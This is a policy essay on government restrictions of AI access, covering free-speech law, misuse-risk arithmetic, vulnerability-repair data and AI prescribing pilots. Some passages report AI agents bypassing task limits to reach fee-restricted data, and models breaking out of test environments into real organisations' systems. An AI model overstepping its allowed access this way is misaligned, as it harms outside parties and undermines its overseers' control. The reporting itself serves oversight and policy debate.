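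These positions suit different kinds of requests, so they conflict less than they seem to. A candidate who has a model polish her speech is using a tool to express herself. Someone who asks how to make a virus more contagious is seeking information. Rules against catastrophic misuse mostly concern requests for information, so the user's right to receive it may matter more than anyone's right to speak.

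Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, which serve as instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein (2024) takes the same view of weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the point unsettled but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. If weights are unprotected, a government could more easily forbid a company to publish a model's weights than forbid a researcher to publish a paper on how to train one.

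### The right to receive information

The First Amendment protects willing listeners as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The decision rested on the rights of the American addressees, since the foreign senders had no American rights to assert. The case is closely relevant to user vetting, which also makes people identify themselves before they can receive information.

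Salib accepts that users have a right to listen, but considers it weak when the speaker has no rights. He thinks the government would then need only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason. That test comes from a 1972 case about a visa for a Belgian scholar, and courts defer to the government unusually heavily on immigration. A judge might find *Lamont* a better guide, at least for ordinary questions about politics or science.

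In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against a chatbot company, a trial court considered in 2025 whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The court let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech" but declined at that stage to hold that the output was protected, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*.

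### How strong a reason would the government need?

The answer depends on how a court classifies the restriction.

| Type of restriction | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| A ban on publishing particular information | Publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| A limit on protected speech because of its subject | The limit is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest (strict scrutiny) |
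| A limit that ignores content, or that regulates a tool for speech | The limit serves an important interest without restricting much more than it needs to (intermediate scrutiny) |
| A limit on hearing a speaker who has no rights, in Salib's view | A legitimate and genuine reason |

A filter that blocks answers about biological weapons singles out a subject, so it could well face strict scrutiny. Governments seldom pass that test, but Mark and Scher think a precise rule against catastrophic misuse could. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States.

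A ban on helping people make biological weapons looks easier to defend. Mark and Scher expect more trouble for rules against loss of control, because some courts may find that risk too speculative. They wrote before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an incident that would give the government more concrete evidence.

Some restrictions would fail even under a lenient test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defended a California safety bill in 2024, but says courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. It also says a regulator would probably face legal trouble if it deliberately set safety standards no model could meet.

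### The hydrogen bomb article

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which bans speech before publication instead of penalizing it afterwards. *United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is a rare case in which a court imposed one. The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret", an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never had access to government files.

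The district judge stopped publication. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage a cherished freedom, but wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war that would end all freedoms. The appeals court never ruled, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing similar information.

The judge's comparison would help a government that wanted to stop a model from explaining how to start a pandemic, but the decision only partly applies to AI. It does not bind other courts, and no higher court has endorsed it. The judge also had a statute that specifically covered the information, and Congress has passed nothing similar for AI. Finally, he was considering one finished article whose danger experts could assess, whereas a ban on a general-purpose model would block millions of unwritten answers,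 nearly all of them harmless. Blocking a list of specific biological techniques would be closer to the case than the June shutdown was.

The end of the case also shows how enforcement can fail. The injunction lost its purpose as soon as one other newspaper printed the information. Similarly, a restriction on a closed model becomes less effective when an open-weight model can produce the same outputs.

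### The encryption code

The Bernstein litigation concerned the same kind of export rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government told him he needed a licence, at first under the arms export rules. The Commerce Department later took over responsibility for such software.

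A district court ruled for Bernstein, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. The panel held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. It found the licensing rules to be an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and left refused applicants without proper judicial review. But the full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then loosened its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Other courts may therefore find the rulings for Bernstein persuasive, but they don't have to follow them.

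Mark and Scher read the case as denying protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, and they compare weights to object code. The panel left that question open because Snuffle was source code. The comparison may still be sound, since people do not write weights or read them to learn one another's ideas. Later courts have mostly looked at what code does. They upheld a law against software that breaks copy protection, and one let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting a program that simulates nuclear reactions.

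The objection to unlimited discretion in *Bernstein* is the part of the case that best applies to AI access. The Supreme Court has long required licensing systems for speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, with the burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts relax these requirements when a licence does not depend on content, as with a permit to use a park. The trusted-partner programme has no published standards and, as far as outsiders can tell, no route to appeal. If a court decided that the First Amendment protects access to a model, the programme would be very hard to defend. A statutory system like the one Anthropic proposed, with listed faults and fast court review, would be much more likely to survive a challenge.

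### When a request becomes coercion

The government can also restrict access without issuing an order, as when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The main precedent on such informal pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because she disliked its advocacy. She allegedly offered to go easier on one insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if these allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech.

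A court would look at what officials told OpenAI, what power they had over the company and whether it reasonably understood the request as a threat. The request came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, which helps a challenger. But the regulator in *Vullo* had allegedly acted against a viewpoint, whereas the officials in June were worried about hacking. A challenger would also have to persuade the court that limiting access to a model suppresses protected speech. OpenAI may not want to sue a regulator it must deal with again, but someone else might be able to, since the plaintiff in *Vullo* was the group that lost its insurers, not the insurers.

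The clearest recent limit comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to name the company a supply chain risk or to compel it to provide its services on the grounds that they were essential to national security. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

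On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a hearing and broken the statute on supply chain risks. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She added that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes, but may not use that choice as an excuse to cut a critic off from other customers.

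The ruling may not last. Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight it, and MeriTalk reports that a related Anthropic case had a different outcome, which could eventually bring the dispute to the Supreme Court. The ruling also came too late to save much of Anthropic's business with the department, which had already moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors by June.

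The dispute also raised suspicions that the June letter was retaliation. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, calls the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. But Anthropic won its case with a detailed record of officials' emails, meetings and public statements. Nobody has produced a comparable record about the June letter, and the jailbreak report gives the government another explanation for it.

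### Buying power

A government can lawfully set many conditions on what it buys. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) explains how this could turn the voluntary review of frontier models into a requirement. An agency might first score bidders higher if their models have been through the review. Once most bidders comply, it can make the review a condition of bidding. Security checks for cloud services developed in much the same way, starting as government guidance, then becoming a practical necessity for selling to agencies, and only later entering a statute.

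Conditions in government contracts can also affect companies that have never signed one. A defence contractor that builds its product on another company's model may have to demand the same commitments from that model's developer. Refusing would be expensive for the developer but legal, so this pressure is hard to challenge as coercion.

A losing bidder can contest the visible terms of a contract but may be unable to contest the classified test behind them, and the June executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass. She wants CAISI to publish the standards and methods, accredit outside testers, and keep only the details of threats in a classified annex. But the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, according to a Wall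 Street Journal report that she cites.

### What Congress and the courts might settle

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in May that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared. They wanted Congress to set stable rules. On 4 June, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a 269-page bipartisan discussion draft of an AI bill, according to Spencer Fane.

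Private plaintiffs are seeking much broader restrictions through the courts. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze their development of AI, citing cyberattacks and catastrophic risk (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). If they won, a judge would restrict the companies without any decision by the Commerce Department or the White House.

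The Remote Access Security Act would do more to settle the dispute over the June letter. If Congress passed it, BIS would have a clear basis for controlling foreigners' remote use of items its regulations cover. The department would still have to show that a model is such an item, and a customer in Legion's position would have to rely much more on the First Amendment.

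## Which catastrophic risks does restricted access reduce?

Government restrictions on access to AI outputs can delay misuse by outsiders, but they rarely stop it for good. They can also limit the harm from agents that many people use. They do little to prevent a developer from losing control of a model before release, and they probably only slightly slow a race in which sales of each model pay for a more dangerous one.

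### When is it worth restricting a capability?

Anderljung and Hazell treat misuse as a chain of events. A person acquires the means to do harm, some of which may come from AI, and uses them. This causes harm, and society responds. A government can withhold the means, limit the harm or punish the offender. It can usually target the later steps more precisely, because officials know more by then. At the first step, a developer often can't tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a criminal or from the network's own security staff.

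Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability only when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to restrict it. Nuclear weapons clearly meet the first two conditions. Defence against them is unreliable and retaliation could escalate a war, so states try to stop them from spreading. Engineered pandemics seem to meet both conditions too. But defenders can repair software flaws, so the case for withholding a hacking model depends partly on how fast they do it.

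The framework also has a quantitative part, which multiplies two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it.

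Suppose one request in a million seeks help with an attack, and a filter that nobody gets round blocks 90% of those requests and 1% of all the others. Its targetedness ratio is 90, but out of every million requests, it blocks about 10,000 harmless ones and 0.9 harmful ones. The filter is therefore worthwhile only if the average misuse does more harm than about 11,000 ordinary answers do good. An attack that could kill thousands of people easily meets that condition, but a fraudulent email probably doesn't.

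Anderljung and Hazell apply their framework to a 2021 case in which two researchers altered a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, an old laptop had listed more than 40,000, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell would put such models behind a controlled service that blocks highly toxic designs, with an approval process for researchers who work on countermeasures. They accept that some people could still train their own models, since the 2021 researchers used public data and software, but think it helps to reduce the number who can do harm. They expect checks on companies that synthesise chemicals to matter even more.

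### Ten attackers and a substitute

The filter example assumed that refused users give up, but many would turn to another model. In an invented case, ten people each intend an attack, and their chances of success depend on the best model they can get.

| Best model available | Chance that each person succeeds | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
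| Open-weight model | 3% | 0.3 | 26% |
| Frontier model | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |

Access to the frontier model raises expected successes from 0.1 without AI to 0.5. If vetting keeps all ten people from using it, they use the open-weight model instead, and expected successes fall to 0.3. Perfect vetting therefore removes only half of the added risk while the open-weight model is available.

If the vetting wrongly admits two of the ten, the expected number of successes is 0.34. Perfecting the checks would reduce that by another 0.04, and also depriving all ten of the open-weight model would reduce it by a further 0.2. A government in this position would gain much more from restricting the open-weight model than from asking applicants for more documents, though the model is also much harder to control.

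The benefit ends when an open-weight model reaches 5%, which would take between two and ten months on the estimates given earlier. A patient attacker can wait that long, so the delay prevents an attack only if he loses interest, the police find him, or defenders use the time to make the attack harder.

The open-weight substitute also reduces the restriction's harm to lawful users, because a scientist who is refused access can use it too. It may therefore reduce both the benefits and the harms of the restriction while leaving the targetedness ratio about the same.

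### How much did AI help novices in a laboratory?

The percentages in the example are invented, and real ones are hard to get. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that directly measured how much ability access to AI models adds. In summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

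Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

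If this estimate held for the ten attackers, a model would raise their expected successes from 0.1 to 0.14, so an access rule could prevent at most 0.04 expected successes. At the top of the range, it could prevent at most 0.16. Both figures are well below the 0.4 in the hypothetical case.

The effect was small even though leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. Many participants also needed to see how the work was done. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

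The trial cannot rule out a larger effect, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is also a poor guide to whether a novice could carry out an attack, because it left out some of the hardest parts. Participants received a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project.

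The models it tested are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and mention that newer biology systems make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the main weaknesses they saw. Developers have had to make decisions about stronger models with less direct evidence. Several of them added safeguards in 2025, which was a sensible precaution but isn't a measure of how large the added risk is.

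AI may help trained users more than novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. If so, the most worrying user might be a malicious graduate student, who could pass a vetting check that stops most novices.

### Does a restricted release give defenders time?

The case for withholding a hacking model is easier to test, because some defenders publish counts of their repairs. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing but did not release it to the public. The company expected others to build equally capable models soon and wanted the most important software repaired first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June.

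Some large organisations used the head start well. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that in about a month the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. But Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public counts leave out partners' repairs to their own software, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mozilla is typical.

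Open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, has done worse. Anthropic searches this software for vulnerabilities and reports them to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list in May, quoted the company's first figures, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
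|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650, so the backlog tripled. The true backlog is smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some of them won't describe real flaws. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight reported flaws by 2 November. Two days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so attackers could download a capable hacking model.

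The security company VulnCheck gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). According to Cornelißen, the figures differ because VulnCheck counts entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every fix that maintainers released, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs, although a released fix protects only the users who install it. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

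Other VulnCheck findings suggest that many of the reports were less urgent than they looked. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. This could be because the flaws were of little use to attackers, or because defenders repaired the useful ones in time, which would be a success for Glasswing.

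In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic hasn't released enough detail for anyone to check. If he is right, attackers could have found the same flaws with public models, and withholding Mythos gained little time. However, an attacker also has to exploit the flaws, and Mythos seems to have had a real lead in doing that. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated attacks that AISI used at the time.

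The main obstacle to fixing flaws was a shortage of people's time. According to Anthropic, serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. By contrast, companies checking their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that any business could buy, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid engineers and did not have to wait for volunteers to read reports.

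Restricted release gave defenders time, and a few well-staffed organisations used it well. But much of the software that everyone shares had too few people available to finish the repairs in that time. A government that withholds a hacking model would get more from the delay if it also paid maintainers.

### Agents that many people use

An agent can do harm even if its user means well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee, though the company judged the impact minimal. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that the cases described in detail came from tasks unrelated to hacking, such as web searches and data collection. In most of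 them, Claude couldn't finish the task within the limits and bypassed them instead of stopping. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of these failures, but people routinely give agents ambiguous tasks.

Vetting users does little to prevent harm that they don't intend. It is meant to identify people with bad intentions, but an honest hospital can give an agent an ambiguous task as easily as anyone else. Limiting how many agents are in use and what they can access does help. If an agent does something harmful once in every million tasks, a billion tasks would produce about 1,000 harmful actions, and ten million would produce about ten.

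Having fewer users reduces the chances of harm, at least from small, unrelated accidents. A catastrophe is more likely to require either one very serious error or the same error in many places at once, which could happen because every copy of a model has the same faults. Limiting use would reduce the harm from a repeated error, but the risk of a single severe error depends more on where an agent works than on how many agents there are. The US trusted-partner programme gave early access to organisations that run critical infrastructure, where a mistake could do the most damage. The programme could therefore exclude nearly all users and still leave much of the risk of a severe error.

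A better argument for restricting access to agents is that a small group can discover faults before a large one depends on the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a few of the company's employees used a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what it had learned. A government could require developers to widen access in steps, and to stop when a step reveals a serious fault. This would delay the harm, and prevent it if the developer can repair the fault. It wouldn't help against a fault that appears only when millions of agents interact.

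### Danger inside the developer

A model can do harm even if no customer uses it, as happened in July when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks afterwards, and in mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold.

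Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet. One case happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. A regulator who only reviewed releases would be unlikely to have found it sooner than the developer did.

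Release approval comes too late to prevent such incidents. Vetting employees wouldn't have helped much either, because the incidents happened during authorised tests, without anyone stealing or misusing the model.

Official testing can add to the danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a government evaluation of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which it no longer does as standard, and the public version's safeguards were off. Evaluators often need to turn safeguards off to see what a model can do, so a law that requires more of these tests should also require secure places to run them. The tests are still worth having, because without them officials might not have learned how the model behaves.

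The companies themselves have started to put controls on earlier stages. After its October report, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models that reach its highest risk level, even if the company doesn't plan to release them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and public release.

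Restricting which customers can use a model does not prevent a catastrophe that begins during training or internal deployment. A government could address that risk by requiring companies to test models on isolated networks, monitor what models do inside the company, and get permission to continue a training run. But these rules govern how companies train models and use them internally, and calling them access restrictions would stretch the term to cover nearly everything a regulator might do.

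Such a rule might even make things slightly worse. If a company has to wait months to release a finished model, its employees will probably use it in the meantime, and outside researchers will have less opportunity to find its faults. Barnett is particularly worried about models that can automate AI research, because merely running one could produce rapid progress. He also thinks developers will be strongly tempted to build them, because they are less obviously dangerous than models that can attack something directly. A company could get most of the value of such a model without selling it to anyone.

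### Would lost sales slow the race?

Access rules might still indirectly reduce the risks that arise inside AI companies. If these companies can't sell their best models freely, they will have less money to train the next ones, and their competitors will have less reason to hurry.

To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose sales pay for half of a developer's next training run and a restriction cuts those sales by a quarter. The developer's compute budget would fall by an eighth. Better algorithms would make up for that in about six weeks if they reduced the compute needed threefold each year, the slower of the rates Barnett cites, or in about twelve days at the faster rate of sixtyfold. If the developer lost all its sales, its budget would halve, and the delay would be between two and eight months.

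The 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were much closer to the mild case. Both ended within three weeks, so they probably had little effect on the next model's budget.

A long restriction could have a larger effect than calculated. Investors fund much of AI development because they expect future sales, and some might withdraw if they thought a government would keep the best models off the market for years. But the effect could also be smaller, because a developer can charge approved customers more or sell to the government. It can also run research on the chips that would have served the public, which could speed up the next model instead of delaying it.

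Competition weakens the argument further. If one company can't sell, its customers can pay a rival at home or abroad, and that money may fund the same race. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly argues that a laboratory that pauses development alone falls behind without making the world much safer, and proposes that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, under verification. Barnett likewise thinks a state that slows its own developers risks falling behind its rivals unless each side can check what the other is doing.

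An access rule could slow the race more if the main AI powers adopted it together and kept it in place for years. They would also have to stop developers from using the withheld models to build better ones. To do that, they would have to inspect what companies run on their own chips, and a government that could do this could limit dangerous training directly.

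## Can a government regulate public trust in AI as it regulates a resource?

A state controls authorisation directly, but it has only some control over how much people rely on an AI model and very little over how much they trust it. A government could leave a model on the market and try to ration people's trust in it, as governments already ration chips, but that would treat trust, reliance and authorisation as one thing.

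### How trust, reliance and authorisation come apart

Believing an AI's outputs, acting on them and having legal permission to act on them can each change without the others, although they often go together. For example, a hospital that believes in an approved diagnostic tool will probably use it.

Trust can fall while reliance stays about the same. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter and agree with its users. A warning about the flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals and competence, by 0.18 and 0.11 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

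People also rely on things they distrust. Schneier gives the example of the local police, whom people have to rely on because the town has no others, and he expects the same to happen with AI. A customer who needs a loan may have to let her bank's AI model screen her application even if she distrusts it.

Authorisation and trust don't always go together. Utah let an AI renew prescriptions even though most of its own medical board objected. A patient may trust a chatbot that tells her she needs an antibiotic, but a pharmacist won't dispense it without a valid prescription.

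### Which of the three behaves like a resource?

The table applies the four-property test for chips to trust, reliance and authorisation. It also shows whether use depletes each one, because chips are scarce in the sense that two customers can't use the same chip's full capacity at once.

| Question | Trust | Reliance | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials detect it? | Only by asking people or guessing from their behaviour | Often in institutions that keep records, rarely in private life | Yes, because the state grants it |
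| Can they withhold it? | No | Partly: they can forbid a clinic to act on an output, but can hardly stop a person at home | Yes |
| Can they measure it? | Roughly, through surveys with no common unit | Roughly, by counting how often people accept wrong advice | Partly, by counting permits, patients or prescriptions |
| Does it come from a few places? | No, each person forms their own beliefs | Partly, because large institutions make many of the weightiest decisions | Yes, usually from one or two agencies |
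| Does use deplete it? | No: good experiences tend to build it, and bad ones destroy it | No: it may become a habit | No, but the state can cap it or take it back |

Trust is least like a resource when it comes to withholding. A government can leave a buyer with fewer chips by stopping a shipment, but it cannot withhold public trust in the same way, because people form their views of a model by using it and by listening to others.

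Trust resembles a shared resource in one respect, because one company's misconduct may reduce trust in its honest competitors, much as one fleet's overfishing can deplete a fishery for everyone. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to a manipulative AI agent and then learned what it had been trying to do. Afterward they trusted AI in general less, whether or not the interface had exposed the agent's tactics during the conversation. The researchers measured trust soon after the experience, so the loss may not last. Governments have good reason to protect this shared reputation, but doing so means preserving trust rather than rationing it.

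### Utah's prescribing pilots

A state's control over authorisation is clearest in medicine. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Even an AI with perfect judgement therefore could not produce a valid prescription unless the law allowed it.

In 2024, Utah created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign agreements that relax a state rule for a company. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the relevant profession must also sign each agreement. An agreement covers one named company, one product and a defined set of tasks. It lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice by the same period.

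The first prescribing pilot opened in January 2026 and let a system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and on 20 April it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, check for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the medicine still works.

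The state refused the next day. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that the board's role was advisory and that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The early results were fairly good. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and the physicians reported the data themselves.

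The state later tightened the terms. Doctronic had needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could move to lighter supervision, but now needs 250 within each group of medicines. The state also removed two drugs from the list. The board set up a working group that reviews new proposals.

On 5 October, Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health start new treatments, though only for mild to moderate acne. Adult patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and photograph their faces from five angles. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin. It must refuse or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

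ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how supervision loosens in three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
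- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a human.

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. It must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

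This is close to literal rationing. Officials decide which drugs the AI may prescribe, to how many patients and under how much supervision, and they can loosen these limits as evidence comes in. But this evidence is good enough only for low-stakes uses. If the AI made a serious error once in every 1,000 patients, a pilot with 500 patients would still have a 61% chance of finding none. That may be tolerable for acne creams, but a pilot of this size could not show that an AI was safe to run a power grid, where one rare error might be a disaster. The Utah office accepts a similar point and is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do serious harm that is hard to undo.

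Utah is also trying to authorise the AI without adding to people's trust in it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the arrangement is not an endorsement and forbids Nolla from implying one in its advertising. Patients may not notice the distinction. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, quotes Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who said that Utah's refill pilot, whatever people call it, is "giving something that is not human a medical license". A patient who knows that the state lets an AI prescribe could reasonably take this as a sign that the AI is good at it.

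### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois used the same kind of power to close a market. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. A therapist may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and prepare notes, but needs the client's written consent to use it on a recorded session. The therapist may not let the AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or make decisions independently. The AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

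State representative Bob Morgan, who sponsored the bill, told Marketplace (2025) that it targeted bots "pretending to be a therapist". The law therefore depends heavily on what a company claims to offer. It exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy, and it doesn't penalise people who ask a chatbot for help. AEI, a conservative think tank, identifies general chatbots as a gap in the law, because OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT as a therapist but many people use it as one.

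Someone in Chicago can therefore still describe her depression to ChatGPT after the ban. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* cites a May 2024 YouGov poll in which 55% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they would be more comfortable discussing mental health concerns with an AI chatbot than with a human. The ban might send some people from a specialised therapy app to a general chatbot that wasn't designed for therapy.

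The law still constrains institutions. A clinic in Illinois can't lawfully replace its therapists with a chatbot, even if its managers or patients trust it.

Other states can try to use existing licensing laws against general chatbots. The Texas attorney general has investigated whether large technology companies' chatbots were providing mental health services without proper accreditation, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). If that approach succeeded, a company might have to stop its chatbot from giving certain answers. That would restrict output, but the state would still not control users' trust.

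### Liability, certificates and courtrooms

Liability limits reliance on AI by making mistakes expensive. In Utah's pilots, every AI prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside money for claims, and it can't use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. An insurer that thinks the AI is too risky can raise its price or refuse coverage. Either would restrict reliance without an official having to judge how much the public should trust the AI.

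It is less clear who is liable when the AI is wrong. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company behind the AI is equally responsible, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. Liability can also extend to uses that no state has authorised. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT.

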